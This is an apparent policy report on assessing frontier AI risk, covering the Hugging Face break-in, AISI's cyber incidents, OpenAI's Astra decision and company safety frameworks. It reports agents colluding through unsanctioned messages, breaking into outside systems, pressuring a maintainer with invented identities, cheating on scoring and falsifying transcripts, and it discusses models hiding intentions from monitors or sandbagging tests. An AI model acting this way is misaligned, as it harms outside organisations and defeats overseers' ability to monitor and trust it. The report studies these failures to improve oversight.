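An invented example shows how much more dangerous skill and a tendency to stray can be together than apart. Suppose an AI agent harms an outside company only if it goes beyond its assigned task and is skilled enough to break in. A skilled agent that goes beyond its task 0.1% of the time and then succeeds 90% of the time has a 0.09% chance of causing harm. An unskilled agent that goes beyond its task 10% of the time and then succeeds 1% of the time has a 0.1% chance. An agent with the first agent's skill and the second's tendency to stray has a 9% chance,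 about a hundred times that of either of the others.

### The Hugging Face incident

The break-in at Hugging Face in July 2026 involved this combination of skill and straying, along with coordination among agents. CSIS calls it an early case of dangerous capabilities and loss of control "multiplying risk". According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the model mainly responsible was an internal research model that the company never intended to release. Safety checks that began just before release would therefore never have covered it.

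OpenAI identified four patterns of misaligned behaviour that contributed: cheating, persisting with tasks that seemed impossible, communicating without permission, and adopting goals from other agents. The agents were supposed to work separately, but they found a way to exchange messages and began to divide up the work. Some stopped working on their own tasks and looked for things useful to the group.

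Two staff members of METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI models, investigated the agents' behaviour with a researcher from Redwood Research, an AI safety group. Their report, *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), found that about 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 of them joined the attack. The group achieved things its members could not have achieved alone, often because some agents risked failing their own tasks to get information for the others.

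Another invented calculation suggests why communication between agents matters. Suppose each of 1,200 agents has a 1 in 1,000 chance of finding a way to break a rule. If they work separately, about one of them will find it on average. If they share what they find, all 1,200 will have it as soon as one agent finds it. The chance that at least one does is about 70%, so on average about 840 agents will have it. Testing one agent at a time would give the same result in both cases.

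A few spot checks might also have missed the problem. OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents, most of which never joined the exchange. If there were 30,000, a random sample of 20 would have had a 44% chance of including none of the 1,200. Some of the agents that found the messages also recognised that the attack was wrong and refused to take part.

The attack seems to have been pointless even as a way to cheat. METR concluded that the agents carried it out mainly to learn how the automatic scoring worked. They assumed that the scoring would check their methods, but OpenAI's version didn't, and OpenAI reports that the attack didn't improve their scores.

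The two accounts largely agree, but METR depended on OpenAI for its data, so they aren't fully independent. METR's team spent six days at the company and had to use AI tools, which it describes as often unreliable, to get through the huge volume of records. OpenAI could also redact the report, although METR says OpenAI removed nothing important to the conclusions beyond what the report mentions.

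### When testing causes the harm

The evaluation created risk. OpenAI ran it with weaker safeguards than its public products have, to measure what the models could do. It later found that the model's tendency to compromise computer systems could fall more than a hundredfold when the model ran with ChatGPT's usual software and instructions. An accurate estimate of the risk from public use could therefore have been very low even though the risk during testing was high.

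The tasks made matters worse. Before the incident, 198 of the evaluation's 898 tasks had never been solved by any OpenAI model, and some of the tasks were impossible by mistake. These 198 made up 93% of the tasks that the agents discussed with each other. OpenAI already had a system that monitors a model's written reasoning, but it wasn't running on these evaluations. The company estimates that the system would have alerted the security team more than a day before the break-in.

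AISI had its own incident later that month. Its *Incident Report* (2026) describes 122 runs of a cyber challenge. In 10 of them, an agent took unauthorised action against real people or organisations. AISI counted 19 such actions, 17 by Anthropic's Mythos 5 and two by GPT-5.6 Sol. In the most serious case, an agent tried to get malicious code into a public software project and invented identities to pressure the person who had to approve it. That person refused, and AISI found no evidence of resulting harm.

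In this case, AISI had deliberately given the agents internet access, so they didn't have to escape from anything. It had also switched off the developers' filters against cyber misuse. Some instructions wrongly led agents to believe they couldn't succeed within the rules. AISI doesn't think these instructions fully explain the behaviour, because agents sometimes acted the same way when their instructions were correct.

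Running more tests makes a capability estimate more precise but gives the model more opportunities to do harm, so even a very low rate of such incidents matters when developers run many tests. The Indian Express reports that Anthropic reviewed more than 141,000 cyber evaluation runs and found three in which its models had gained unauthorised access to real organisations' systems. That is about 1 in 47,000. At this rate, 1,000 runs have a 2% chance of causing at least one break-in, and 141,000 runs have a 95% chance.

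AISI's rate of 10 in 122 isn't comparable with Anthropic's much lower one, because AISI counted attempts and Anthropic counted successful break-ins. Some of AISI's agents also found and used what an earlier agent had left online, so the ten runs were not independent. The figures do show that the Hugging Face incident wasn't unique. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations* reports that METR has documented 44 cases in which agents from major developers acted against their users' intentions, left a test environment or faked results.

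AISI paused its riskiest cyber evaluations and resumed most of its testing around the start of October, according to AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026). It made three changes:

- Testers now have to justify giving an agent internet access, which was previously routine in this kind of test, and they control that access more closely.
- AISI monitors evaluations while they are running, so that it can flag or block actions outside the task. In July, general security monitoring had raised the alarm only after the agents had acted.
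- Test designers assume that a capable model may try to go beyond its task, and limit in advance what it could do. They also check that the task has a solution within the rules.

Anthropic set stricter rules for the outside companies that test its models. ITPro's *Anthropic resumes model testing after recent cyber incidents* reports that these companies must now run tests without internet access, monitor them continuously and check whether the tasks are possible. This is safer, but an agent without internet access can't download the tools that a real attacker would use, so its score may be too low. AISI is trying to keep its tests more realistic and accepts more risk to do so.

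A developer can include the risk from testing in its total by estimating the chance of an incident per run and multiplying by the number of runs. It would have to make this estimate before testing begins, when it knows least about the model. AISI's *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (2026) warns that risks now appear earlier, during development.

### One error behind several tests

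Passing several tests is much less reassuring if they could all be wrong for the same reason. Suppose a developer has four tests, each with a 90% chance of detecting a different dangerous ability. If the tests fail independently, a model with all four abilities has a 1 in 10,000 chance of passing everything. But if there is a 5% chance that the model recognises when it is being tested and deliberately does badly on all four, its chance of passing everything is at least 5%, about 500 times as high.

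Such an error also raises the total risk. In the example with four independent risks of 1%, suppose there is a 10% chance that the tests share a flaw and each risk is really 10%. The chance of at least one catastrophe is then:

0.9 × 3.9% + 0.1 × 34.4% ≈ 7%

Almost half of this risk comes from the possibility that the tests are wrong. More tests of the same kind would hardly reduce that part, however well the model did on them.

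Evaluation awareness, a model's recognition that it is being tested, could cause this kind of error. Cheating could too, although it would tend to make scores too high. In July 2026 AISI reported finding cheating in all of its cyber capability evaluations. METR found that agents in the Hugging Face incident had falsified parts of about 7% of the transcripts it examined, all on a small scale. If models became better at falsifying transcripts, every assessment that used them would be less reliable.

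Developers can also share a source of error. ITPro reports that the same outside testing firm was involved in incidents with models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta. If developers use the same testers, benchmarks and training methods, ten favourable assessments may provide much less evidence than ten independent ones.

The best remedy is to use kinds of evidence that would fail for different reasons. Grey and Segerie suggest combining tests of behaviour with methods that examine a model's internal workings. Those methods might detect the right answers inside a model that deliberately gives wrong ones, though they have errors of their own. Monitoring after release also helps, but only once people are exposed to the risk.

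### Risks that no test covers

If a developer leaves a risk out of its assessment, the total is the same as if it had estimated that risk at zero. Maynard calls risks that institutions neglect "orphan risks". He compared documents that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta published between 2023 and 2026, and identified four things that affect whether a company includes a risk: how measurable it is, how severe it is, whether anyone can audit it, and how much managing it would disadvantage the company against its competitors.

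His main example is persuasion. OpenAI's 2023 framework treated it as one of four tracked risks, with its own scale from low to critical. In April 2025 OpenAI removed it, saying that it didn't fit a framework for preventing specified severe harms and that the company would deal with it through usage policies and misuse investigations. In May 2026 OpenAI covered much of the same risk again, under the name "harmful manipulation", in a document written to meet legal requirements in California and the European Union.

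Maynard argues that the law had changed much more than the risk had. The dates support this, but it's unclear from public documents how much competition influenced the decision to remove persuasion. OpenAI had a reasonable case for focusing on the most severe harms, since a framework that tried to cover everything might cover nothing well. But persuasion no longer had a published threshold, so outsiders couldn't tell what level of it would lead the company to act.

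This would matter less if developers chose their categories by comparing all the risks. But *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) found that OpenAI chose its categories before developing its threat models, the scenarios for how harm could happen, and found little evidence that the company had systematically ranked those scenarios.

A minimum level of severity also leaves out harms that are small for each person but widespread. If a model cost ten million people $50 each per year, the total would be $500 million, about four times the added damage in the hospital example, but no single event would come close to hundreds of billions of dollars. *Frontier AI Safety and Governance 2026* (2026) puts effects on society and on how people think in a separate class because they accumulate over time. Testing one model before release measures these effects poorly.

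Open-ended red-teaming can find some risks that nobody has named. Developers can also read samples of what agents did and study incidents at other companies. In late May, several weeks before the break-in, a team at OpenAI noticed agents leaving messages and getting forbidden internet access. But the managers who handled a related security problem in early July didn't understand how significant this was. OpenAI now has clearer rules about who must respond to a warning. For the most severe alerts, staff should pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false.

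A record of incidents can give a rough idea of how much remains unknown. Suppose investigators sort 40 incidents into types, and 10 of them are the only example of their type. The Good–Turing estimate, a standard statistical method, puts the chance that the next incident will be of a new type at 10 in 40, or 25%. The method assumes that future incidents come from the same source as past ones, so the true chance is probably higher with new and more capable models. It also doesn't estimate how severe a new type would be.

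### Four ways to combine the results

*Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* notes that the EU's AI Act, California's SB 53 and the commitments developers made in Seoul all call for risk assessments but mostly don't specify how to do them. A developer can therefore choose how to combine its results, and that choice can determine whether a model passes.

Suppose, as an invented example, that Model A has a 0.9% chance per year of causing each of four catastrophes. Model B has a 1.2% chance per year of causing the first and a 0.1% chance of causing each of the others. If the risks are independent, the chance of at least one catastrophe in a year is 3.6% for Model A and 1.5% for Model B.

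| Rule | Model A | Model B | What the rule hides |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single score: the average must be below 1% | Passes | Passes | A high risk in one area, and the size of the total |
| Worst category: every risk must be below 1% | Passes | Fails | The build-up of moderate risks |
| Profile: report all four risks side by side | No verdict | No verdict | How the developer weighs them when it decides |
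| Shared budget: the total must be below 2% | Fails | Passes | Which harms use up the budget, and errors in the estimates |

A single score makes models easy to compare, but it needs a common unit, and a reader who sees only the score can't tell how the developer converted each risk into that unit. An average also falls if the developer adds a fifth category with almost no risk, even though the model is no safer.

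The worst-category rule prevents good results in biology from making up for bad ones in cyberattack, and it works without a common unit because each area can have its own limit. However, Model A passes under this rule even though its total risk is more than twice that of Model B. The rule also leaves out any danger that comes only from a combination of abilities, as the other rules do unless someone estimates the combination separately.

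A profile preserves the most information and is the most honest choice when the units can't be compared. But two executives could reach opposite decisions from the same profile, and the one who wants to release the model can emphasise whichever categories look best. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* lists such trade-offs, when uncertainty is high and the effects are hard to quantify, among the field's unsolved problems.

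A shared budget is the only one of the four that limits the total. *CENTRY* proposes a budget with limits for different parts of an AI system, such as its data, hardware and models, and a developer could divide a budget by type of harm in the same way. The main weakness is that underestimating the risk in one area allows more risk in another. Under a 1% budget, if the biology team reports a risk of 0.1% when the true risk is 1%, the cyber team may use the 0.9% that appears to remain.

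Using two of these rules together would work better than using any one alone. A developer that required each risk to be below 1% and the total to be below 2% would reject both models. It could also publish the profile to show outsiders how close each risk was to its limit. The developer should reserve part of the 2% for incidents during testing and for unidentified risks. The size of this reserve would be a guess, but without a reserve the developer would in effect be assuming that those risks are zero.

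An industry-wide risk budget needs someone to divide it among developers. If a regulator allowed a total risk of 1% a year and gave ten developers 0.1% each, an eleventh could enter only if the others accepted less or the regulator raised the total.

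## How far existing frameworks join their tests

A rule for combining risks only helps if a developer commits to it before seeing the results. Developers make such commitments in their safety frameworks. Four questions help to judge how far a framework gets from separate tests to one decision:

- Does a test result lead to a decision that the developer stated in advance?
- Does the developer derive its thresholds from a risk model?
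- Does it estimate the residual risk, which remains after safeguards?
- Does it consider the different kinds of harm together?

By the end of 2025, most companies had at least partly specified how test results would affect their decisions. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), METR's comparison of twelve companies' policies, found that nine set capability thresholds, nine gave conditions for halting a release, and eight gave conditions for halting development. Only seven said they would try to draw out a model's full abilities in tests. Magic and xAI set thresholds without saying this, although both relied more than most on benchmark scores. A dangerous model could therefore score below a threshold because the test failed to draw out its abilities.

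Such counts don't show what happens when a model reaches a threshold. OpenAI's handling of GPT-6 Astra in August and September 2026 is the clearest example of this so far.

### High and Critical

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* sets two capability levels, High and Critical, in each of three categories: biology and chemistry, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. A High model significantly increases the risk from known routes to severe harm, while a Critical model could open a route with no precedent. OpenAI promises not to release a High model until it has "sufficiently minimized" the associated risks. For a Critical model, it must also meet that standard during development, even if it never plans to release the model.

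The Safety Advisory Group, made up of senior OpenAI staff, approves the threat models behind these levels and recommends safeguards. OpenAI's leaders accept or reject the recommendations, so they decide whether the safeguards are good enough while also running the business that would sell the model. A committee of the board oversees their decisions.

As summarized in Help Net Security's *OpenAI locks down Astra over potential critical cyber capabilities* (2026), a model is Critical in cybersecurity if it can find previously unknown flaws in secure systems, or plan and carry out sophisticated attacks on well-protected targets, with little or no human guidance. Either ability is enough, so a model that can find and exploit such flaws counts as Critical even if nobody has shown that it can complete a whole attack.

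### From "cannot rule out" to a restricted release

On 7 August 2026 OpenAI announced that it could not rule out the Critical level for Astra, which was still in development. It said the assessment was preliminary and that it had not yet classified the model. But it immediately paused any work with Astra that didn't meet stricter security requirements, such as isolated test environments and restricted access to networks and tools. Mint's *Why is OpenAI slowing down the release of its new Astra* reports that OpenAI also told the White House it planned to delay the release.

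OpenAI had taken the same approach to biology in 2025. The approach makes sense because tests can't prove that a model lacks an ability. If OpenAI had waited for proof before acting, Astra would have kept running under the weaker rules during testing.

The pause was still in force on 18 August, when OpenAI announced that it was rewriting the whole framework. *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI thought the document, mostly from December 2023, no longer suited the systems it was building. OpenAI had also introduced new monitoring, which was meant to flag worrying activity within 30 minutes and added about 20% to computing costs. Infosecurity Magazine's *OpenAI Tightens AI Safeguards Following Hugging Face Incident* adds that OpenAI would resume Astra work only after moving it to the more secure set-up.

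On 1 September, after more tests, OpenAI concluded that Astra did meet the Critical threshold. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* explains that, given suitable tools and access, the model could find unknown flaws in a wide range of well-protected systems and work out how to exploit them without human guidance at each step. Fried's (2026) *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber capabilities* reports that the model found two such flaws during testing and combined them. The Straits Times' *OpenAI says upcoming model is so capable it requires stronger guardrails* notes that no earlier OpenAI model had triggered the framework's tougher safeguards.

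OpenAI announced the release plan on the same day. Most users would get a version with limited cyber abilities, and only a small group of testers would get the full version. OpenAI had trained the model to refuse harmful cyber requests more reliably and added monitoring that could stop a task. Fried reports that the company expected false alarms, some in work unrelated to cybersecurity. A ChatGPT user might have to review a flagged action, while a program using the model through OpenAI's developer interface would have its task stopped. OpenAI also accepted that the limits would block some legitimate work by people defending their own systems.

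The rollout to selected organisations began on 3 September, less than four weeks after the first announcement.

### What the Astra decision joined up

The framework worked best at turning a test result into action during development. OpenAI restricted Astra because of preliminary results, before it had to, even though doing so put the company at some disadvantage.

The link from safeguards to release was much looser. Financial Express' *OpenAI’s Astra crosses a critical cybersecurity threshold. Here’s why it matters* reports OpenAI's belief that the safeguards sufficiently minimised the risk of severe harm. This is a judgement about the remaining risk, without an estimate of it. OpenAI could have announced the same thing whether it thought the safeguards removed 60% of the added harm or 99%, so an outsider who disagreed would have had no figure to dispute.

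OpenAI bases its thresholds on threat models, so they specify what could go wrong. But the definition of Critical includes no estimate of how likely the harm is or how large it would be. Without these estimates, nobody can tell whether a model rated Critical in cybersecurity is about as dangerous as one rated Critical in biology, or a hundred times more dangerous.

OpenAI partly joined capability and propensity. None of its three categories covers what a model tends to do, but Fried reports that OpenAI designed Astra's safeguards to stop both malicious users and unauthorised actions by the model itself. After the Hugging Face incident, OpenAI would have found it hard to consider only the users.

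### Safety cases for training

In *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published on 28 September, OpenAI argues that developers should have to write structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier run of reinforcement learning, the stage of training in which a model attempts tasks and is rewarded for success. Ideally the documentation would amount to a safety case. OpenAI calls this an "aspirational north star" because new abilities keep emerging, which makes it hard to argue as rigorously as in aviation or nuclear power.

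The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* describes what the early guidelines ask for:

- **Training:** Developers should check their tasks for loopholes and penalise models that exploit them. They should also set limits on how often a model may recognise that it is being tested, and block progress if it exceeds them.
- **Containment:** Developers should use models from the current training run to attack the test environment and find gaps in it, after checking that this is safe.
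- **Monitoring:** A live system should detect misaligned actions, alert a person on call and pause the run automatically. Developers should store the records so that neither an agent nor a member of staff can alter them.

The guidelines also advise against letting automatic graders see a model's written reasoning. If the graders rewarded reasoning that looked harmless, the model could learn to hide its intentions from the monitors.

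The guidelines were more a list of good practices than an argument. In a safety case, the developer would have to explain why these measures together keep the risk acceptable, and what would show that they don't. For instance, the developer would need to say how many misaligned actions the monitor misses and how much harm a missed action could do. The guidelines covered only reinforcement learning and left internal and public use of the models to other rules.

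On 20 September, an OpenAI research model in training used a network configuration mistake to get limited internet access, even though the company had tightened its network isolation the month before. OpenAI halted training and evaluation of its most capable models for 11 days, according to *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情*, from the Chinese technology site IT之家.

### A review at each stage

OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), published on 18 November, extends the approach to a model's whole life, which it divides into research, use by OpenAI's staff, and release to outsiders. A model needs a safety review to move to the next stage. At each stage, OpenAI considers whether the protections together are sufficient, given what the model can do and what it has access to.

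OpenAI relies on different protections as a model moves from research to use by staff. During research, it can't yet trust the model to behave well, so it depends mainly on containment and monitoring and trains frontier models without live internet access. Staff who use a model for real work have to give it more access, so OpenAI then relies more on the model's own behaviour and the controls built into the system.

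This review is the closest OpenAI comes to a single judgement about the whole model. It starts before a release decision, in line with AISI's warning about risks during development. Such a review could have covered the internal research model behind the Hugging Face break-in.

The reviews still leave a lot to discretion, because OpenAI's decisions "may be reviewed" with its Safety Advisory Group but need not be. The protections can also fail together. OpenAI explains that its monitors work better when a model writes down its intentions, such as a plan to cheat. A model that had learned to omit such plans would behave less well and be harder to catch, so counting good behaviour and monitoring as independent protections would overstate overall safety.

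Some of the new safeguards come with figures. IT之家 reports that OpenAI can now halt research models' output within 35 seconds of an order to stop. This figure and the 30-minute target for alerts could together serve as a key control indicator. GPT-6.2 Astra needed more than five hours to break into AISI's simulated company, so an alert after 30 minutes would leave plenty of time to stop a similar attack. But the alert would come too late if an agent that already had access to confidential files sent them out in the first minute. To turn the figures into a threshold, OpenAI would have to work out how much harm each scenario could cause before the model is stopped.

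### The evidence behind the reviews

A review that depends on a model's good behaviour needs evidence of how the model behaves. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* describes three sources. Fixed tests check for known problems, such as bypassing an explicit refusal of permission. Records of real use show how models behave in a wider range of work. "Auditor" agents search for misbehaviour by repeatedly changing the task and watching how the model responds.

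Fixed tests, observation of real use, and auditing each cover some of the gaps in the others. Fixed tests make it easy to compare two models but cover only the problems that someone has already thought of. Real use is more varied, but a rare failure may take a long time to appear, and it may be too serious to wait for. An auditor can look for rare failures on purpose. OpenAI's auditors have found models using other people's credentials, and inventing replacement records for lost data without telling the user. However, finding a failure by trying thousands of variations shows only that it is possible, and a risk estimate also requires knowing how often it would happen in ordinary use.

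OpenAI compared tests with real use and found that models that often reasoned about a test's purpose respected warnings more in real use than in comparable tests. This surprised the researchers, who might have expected better behaviour under observation. Models with better test scores still tended to behave better in real use, so the tests were good enough for choosing the safer of two models. But they gave the wrong rate of misbehaviour, so they could not show whether either model was within a limit on risk.

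OpenAI plans to make the auditors' findings a core part of its safety cases. If it does, it should also report how much searching the auditors did, because finding nothing after an hour is much weaker evidence than finding nothing after a month.

### Anthropic's Risk Reports

Anthropic rewrote its Responsible Scaling Policy in February 2026. The previous version, as quoted in *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, paired each capability threshold with required safeguards meant to reduce the risk to an acceptable level. One threshold was the ability to significantly help people with a basic technical background, such as a science degree, make and use weapons of mass destruction.

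Version 3 puts more weight on periodic Risk Reports, which are meant to explain how a model's capabilities, the threats and the safeguards fit together, and to assess the overall level of risk. In principle, these reports can address residual risk and consider harms together better than a list of thresholds can, because a report can cover a safeguard that protects against several harms, or a weakness that affects all of them.

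But the policy now specifies less of what Anthropic must do if the conclusion is bad. Anthropic had pledged to pause training if its models' capabilities exceeded its ability to control them. Mint reports that the February update scaled back this pledge, on the grounds that the world might end up less safe if a careful company paused while its rivals continued with weaker safeguards.

The argument against pausing is sound when rivals are less careful and would replace most of what the paused company withheld. It has the same weakness as measuring risk against a baseline that includes rival models, because every company can use it at once. It also doesn't justify continuing when the danger comes mainly from a company's own training runs. For example, a model that escapes from a test at Anthropic is just as harmful even if another developer is running similar tests.

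### Meta's threat scenarios

In its *Advanced AI Scaling Framework*, Meta starts by naming catastrophic outcomes in three areas (chemical and biological weapons, cybersecurity, and loss of control). It then works out threat scenarios that could lead to each outcome, identifies the abilities a model would need to make each scenario possible, and uses those abilities to decide what to test. This order is closer to ordinary risk management than choosing tests first and interpreting the scores afterwards.

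Two Meta executives, the Chief AI Officer and the Director of Alignment and Risk, rate the model's risk as critical, high, or moderate or lower, usually based on a version without safeguards. The rating determines which security measures Meta needs before it can consider a release. Meta then assesses the residual risk, usually by going through the threat scenarios again with the safeguards in place. Based on this assessment, either executive can ask for more tests, demand more safeguards or approve the release.

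Of the companies discussed here, Meta gives the clearest account of residual risk as a separate step with its own evidence. It promises to publish enough information to justify its rating and to explain how it judged the safeguards adequate. It also says it will update its report if someone uses the model in a major incident, or if Meta moves the model from closed to open release. The change to open release is important because Meta can't withdraw a model or repair its safeguards once people have their own copies.

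Meta's central test is whether a model would "substantially contribute" to a threat scenario. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* quotes an earlier version, in which the model had to "uniquely enable" the scenario. The new wording is stricter in one respect. Under the old wording, Meta could argue that its model enabled nothing unique if a rival's model gave criminals the same help. But "substantially" has no numerical threshold, so Meta still has to decide how much help is too much.

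Another change may have the opposite effect. In the earlier version, Meta said it would stop development if a model reached the critical threshold and safeguards couldn't reduce the risk. The corresponding sentence in version 2 doesn't mention stopping and refers only to a table of measures. Elsewhere, Meta says it would develop or deploy such a model once safeguards are "defined, implemented, and validated", which still implies that it would wait until then.

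Meta says its assessments capture the "upper bound of risk" by testing models with the tools planned for release. Testing with tools is good practice, but it can't give an upper bound, since users may find better tools later. Meta explains its release decision separately for each risk domain, so its framework doesn't treat two moderate risks as a larger combined risk.

### Shanghai AI Laboratory's zones

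In a risk analysis published in July 2025, Shanghai AI Laboratory separated green, yellow and red zones with two lines. The yellow line gives early warning of a danger, and the red line marks an intolerable one. In the green zone, below the yellow line, a developer can release a model as usual and keep monitoring it. In the yellow zone the developer needs stronger safeguards and a controlled release, and in the red zone it should suspend development or deployment. The laboratory chose its scenarios by considering where a model would run, who or what would cause the harm, and which ability would make the harm possible.

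This clearly links a result to a decision. The yellow line also leaves some room for error, which a single threshold doesn't. All the models tested were in the green or yellow zones, and none had crossed the yellow line for cyberattack. These results cover models from mid-2025 and can't be used to judge the ones that have since broken into Zero Energy.

The laboratory covered seven areas, including collusion between AI systems. None of the twelve company policies that METR compared in December 2025 listed collusion as a threat, yet cooperation between agents was central to the Hugging Face incident seven months later. But the laboratory assigned each area its own zone, so a model just below the red line in four areas gets the same colours as one that has barely crossed the yellow line in each.

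### The EU's process

The European Union has the most complete published process. Its AI Act puts legal duties on the developers of the most capable general-purpose models, and they can show that they comply by signing a Code of Practice. The Safety and Security chapter of the Code sets out the steps:

1. **Identification.** The developer lists the severe, large-scale risks from its model, which the Code calls systemic risks. Four are compulsory: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; cyberattack; harmful manipulation; and loss of control.
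2. **Modelling.** It develops scenarios for how each risk could lead to harm.
3. **Estimation.** It uses these scenarios, model tests and other information to estimate how likely and how severe the harm is. The estimates can be numbers, bands or descriptions.
4. **Acceptance.** It compares the results with criteria that it has set in advance, leaving a safety margin, and goes ahead only if the risks are acceptable.
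5. **Reporting.** Before putting the model on the market, it sends the EU's AI Office a report with its results and its reasons for considering the risks acceptable.

This order matches standard risk management and includes all four links that the company frameworks tend to miss. In particular, the developer must decide whether the overall risk is acceptable, as well as whether each separate risk is. The Code doesn't specify how to combine the separate risks, so a developer could still average them or use any of the other rules compared earlier.

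The acceptance criteria are normally tiers. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* quotes text that requires the tiers to be measurable and defined by a model's capabilities, though developers may add propensities or risk estimates. Each risk must also have at least one tier that the model has not reached. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework could not meet this condition for Astra's cyber abilities, because it has no level above Critical. The condition is useful because a developer whose model has reached the highest tier has no advance commitment about what to do when the next model is more dangerous.

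Developers set their own criteria, which is the main weakness of the process. A company can define a tier generously, estimate the risk in words and conclude that it is acceptable. The AI Office can see and challenge the reasoning, but most of the people at risk can't.

In May 2026, OpenAI announced a second framework, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, which explains how the company's practices meet the EU Code and a Californian law, SB 53 (OpenAI, 2026). The Preparedness Framework remains the basis for OpenAI's most serious decisions. The new framework covers models released to outsiders, and includes internal models only in some cases, where the risk comes from a model getting around human oversight.

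SB 53 requires large developers to publish a framework and follow it. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* notes that developers can be fined up to $1 million for each violation of their own framework, although it is unclear what would count as a violation. The fines give companies a reason to follow their frameworks, but also to word them vaguely.

### SaferAI's grades

SaferAI tried to measure how much the frameworks commit companies to do. In December 2025 its researchers graded twelve frameworks on 65 weighted criteria, taken from the approach of Campos and colleagues and from practice in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. They gave a score, quotations and reasons for each company on each criterion, so readers can see how they reached each grade.

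Anthropic had the highest overall score, at 34%, and Cohere the lowest, at 8%. The median was 18%. SaferAI also calculated that a company would score 54% overall if it copied the best practice among the twelve companies on each criterion.

| Part of risk management | Median score | Copying the best practice on every criterion |
|---|---|---|
| Identifying risks | 16% | 47% |
| Analysing and evaluating risks | 17% | 39% |
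| Treating risks | 21% | 54% |
| Governance | 20% | 75% |

Governance has the most room for quick improvement. Between them, the twelve companies already commit to most of what SaferAI asks for, though no company adopts all of it. They could also borrow governance practices from other industries without waiting for new research. Yet the median score for having a dedicated risk executive was 0%, and seven of the twelve companies scored zero on internal audit.

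Risk analysis turns test results into a judgement of risk, and even the imaginary company would score only 39% on it. Every company scored below 25% on defining a risk tolerance. They tended to use words such as "severe" or "acceptable" without measurable conditions. Most also scored close to zero on searching for unknown risks, and for loss of control they mostly described research they hoped to do rather than safeguards.

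SaferAI's researchers graded the companies against their own organisation's idea of good risk management. A company that prefers written judgement to numerical limits will score badly on some criteria, even if its judgement is good. The grades also go out of date quickly. Anthropic rewrote its policy two months later, and Meta has since replaced the framework METR was comparing at the time.

### What documents can't show

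A company's practice can be better or worse than its framework. OpenAI had a system for monitoring its models' reasoning before the Hugging Face incident but wasn't running it on the evaluation involved. Constantin reports that OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, explained that the company had underestimated what the model could do. Someone grading OpenAI's documents might have given it credit for the system and had no way to learn that it was off. A few weeks later, OpenAI restricted Astra before establishing that the model was Critical, which was more cautious than its framework strictly required.

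The grades also record whether a company has made a commitment, not how well the commitment would work. For example, two companies might both promise to test a model before release, but one might spend a day on it and the other two months. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* lists this among its limitations, along with the subjective judgement involved in scoring.

To learn how companies apply their frameworks in practice, outsiders need records of particular decisions showing what the tests found, who recommended what, and whether the leadership overruled those recommendations. The public knows quite a lot about the timing of the Astra decision but much less about what the Safety Advisory Group recommended or what would have led OpenAI to hold the model back.

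### Fixed thresholds or judgement

Developers have reasonable arguments for keeping some discretion. Microsoft's framework, quoted in *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, uses descriptive thresholds because they offer "important flexibility" across different models and contexts while risk assessment is still developing. A fixed benchmark score can become meaningless within months because every new model exceeds it or the test turns out to have errors.

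In *Developing AI Risk Management With the Same Ambition and Urgency*, Karnofsky (2024) makes the most developed case for starting with imperfect rules. He thinks a mature understanding of AI risk could take decades, which is too long to wait. He therefore suggests that companies treat their frameworks like early versions of a product, publishing rough commitments, discovering the problems by using them, and revising them often. In his view, critics should worry less about how rigorous a framework is and more about how often the company revises it and whether it lists and resolves the important open questions.

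The Astra episode partly supports him. OpenAI used a rough framework, found it no longer fitted, and began to rewrite it. If its staff had been bound to a precise test score, they might have waited for that score before pausing anything.

But frequent revision is only reassuring if outsiders can tell whether a change strengthens or weakens a framework. SaferAI found that some commitments had become weaker over time without a clear explanation, and that companies often reserved the right to act "as appropriate" on matters as serious as a pause. It accepts that this discretion may be practical while the science is uncertain, but objects that outsiders then can't predict what a company will do or check afterwards whether it kept its commitments.

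A company could give up some of this freedom and still keep its judgement by fixing the procedure in advance, including who decides, what evidence they must see and who can veto the release. The thresholds could stay provisional, as long as the company published its reasons whenever it changed one. This would make it harder for the company to quietly change how much risk it accepts when a profitable model is ready, though it wouldn't settle how much risk is acceptable.

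Companies also find it harder to give up discretion alone, since one that holds back may lose ground to one that doesn't. In late 2026 OpenAI proposed shared thresholds, at which every developer would have to show adequate safeguards before going further. According to *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (2026), an AI-assisted news summary, OpenAI suggested judging when a model reaches a threshold partly by perplexity, a measure of how well the model predicts text. Developers could apply this measure consistently, but it is even less directly connected to harm than a score on hacking tasks. The proposal did not specify the exact threshold or what a developer would have to do to pass.

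## What it means to replicate a risk evaluation

Developers could rely on shared thresholds only if they could check one another's results. A team repeats an evaluation when it reruns its own test. Another team reproduces it by running the same tasks with the same code and settings, or replicates it by reaching a consistent result with its own set-up or new data.

If AISI ran GPT-6.2 Astra on Zero Energy another 12 times, it would be repeating its test. A university that borrowed the simulated network and AISI's code would be reproducing the test, along with its faults, such as the misconfigured router that made the models' task easier. If the university built its own network and the model broke into that too, it would have replicated the finding, and the misconfigured router could no longer explain the finding.

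Scientific bodies have used these words differently. In 2019, the US National Academies gave "reproducibility" and "replicability" roughly the meanings above. The ACM, a computing society, used them the other way round until 2020. In laboratory measurement standards, "reproducibility" covers repeating a measurement with a different operator, equipment and location, so it includes some of what the National Academies call replication. A developer that calls its test "reproducible" could therefore mean that outsiders can rerun its code, or that they would get the same result with their own equipment.

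### Scores, claims and judgements of risk

An evaluation produces a score, which the developer uses to support a claim about the model's capability. The developer then uses that claim in a judgement of risk. Another team might confirm the score, the claim or the judgement without confirming the other two.

| What the other team checks | Example | What would count as agreement |
|---|---|---|
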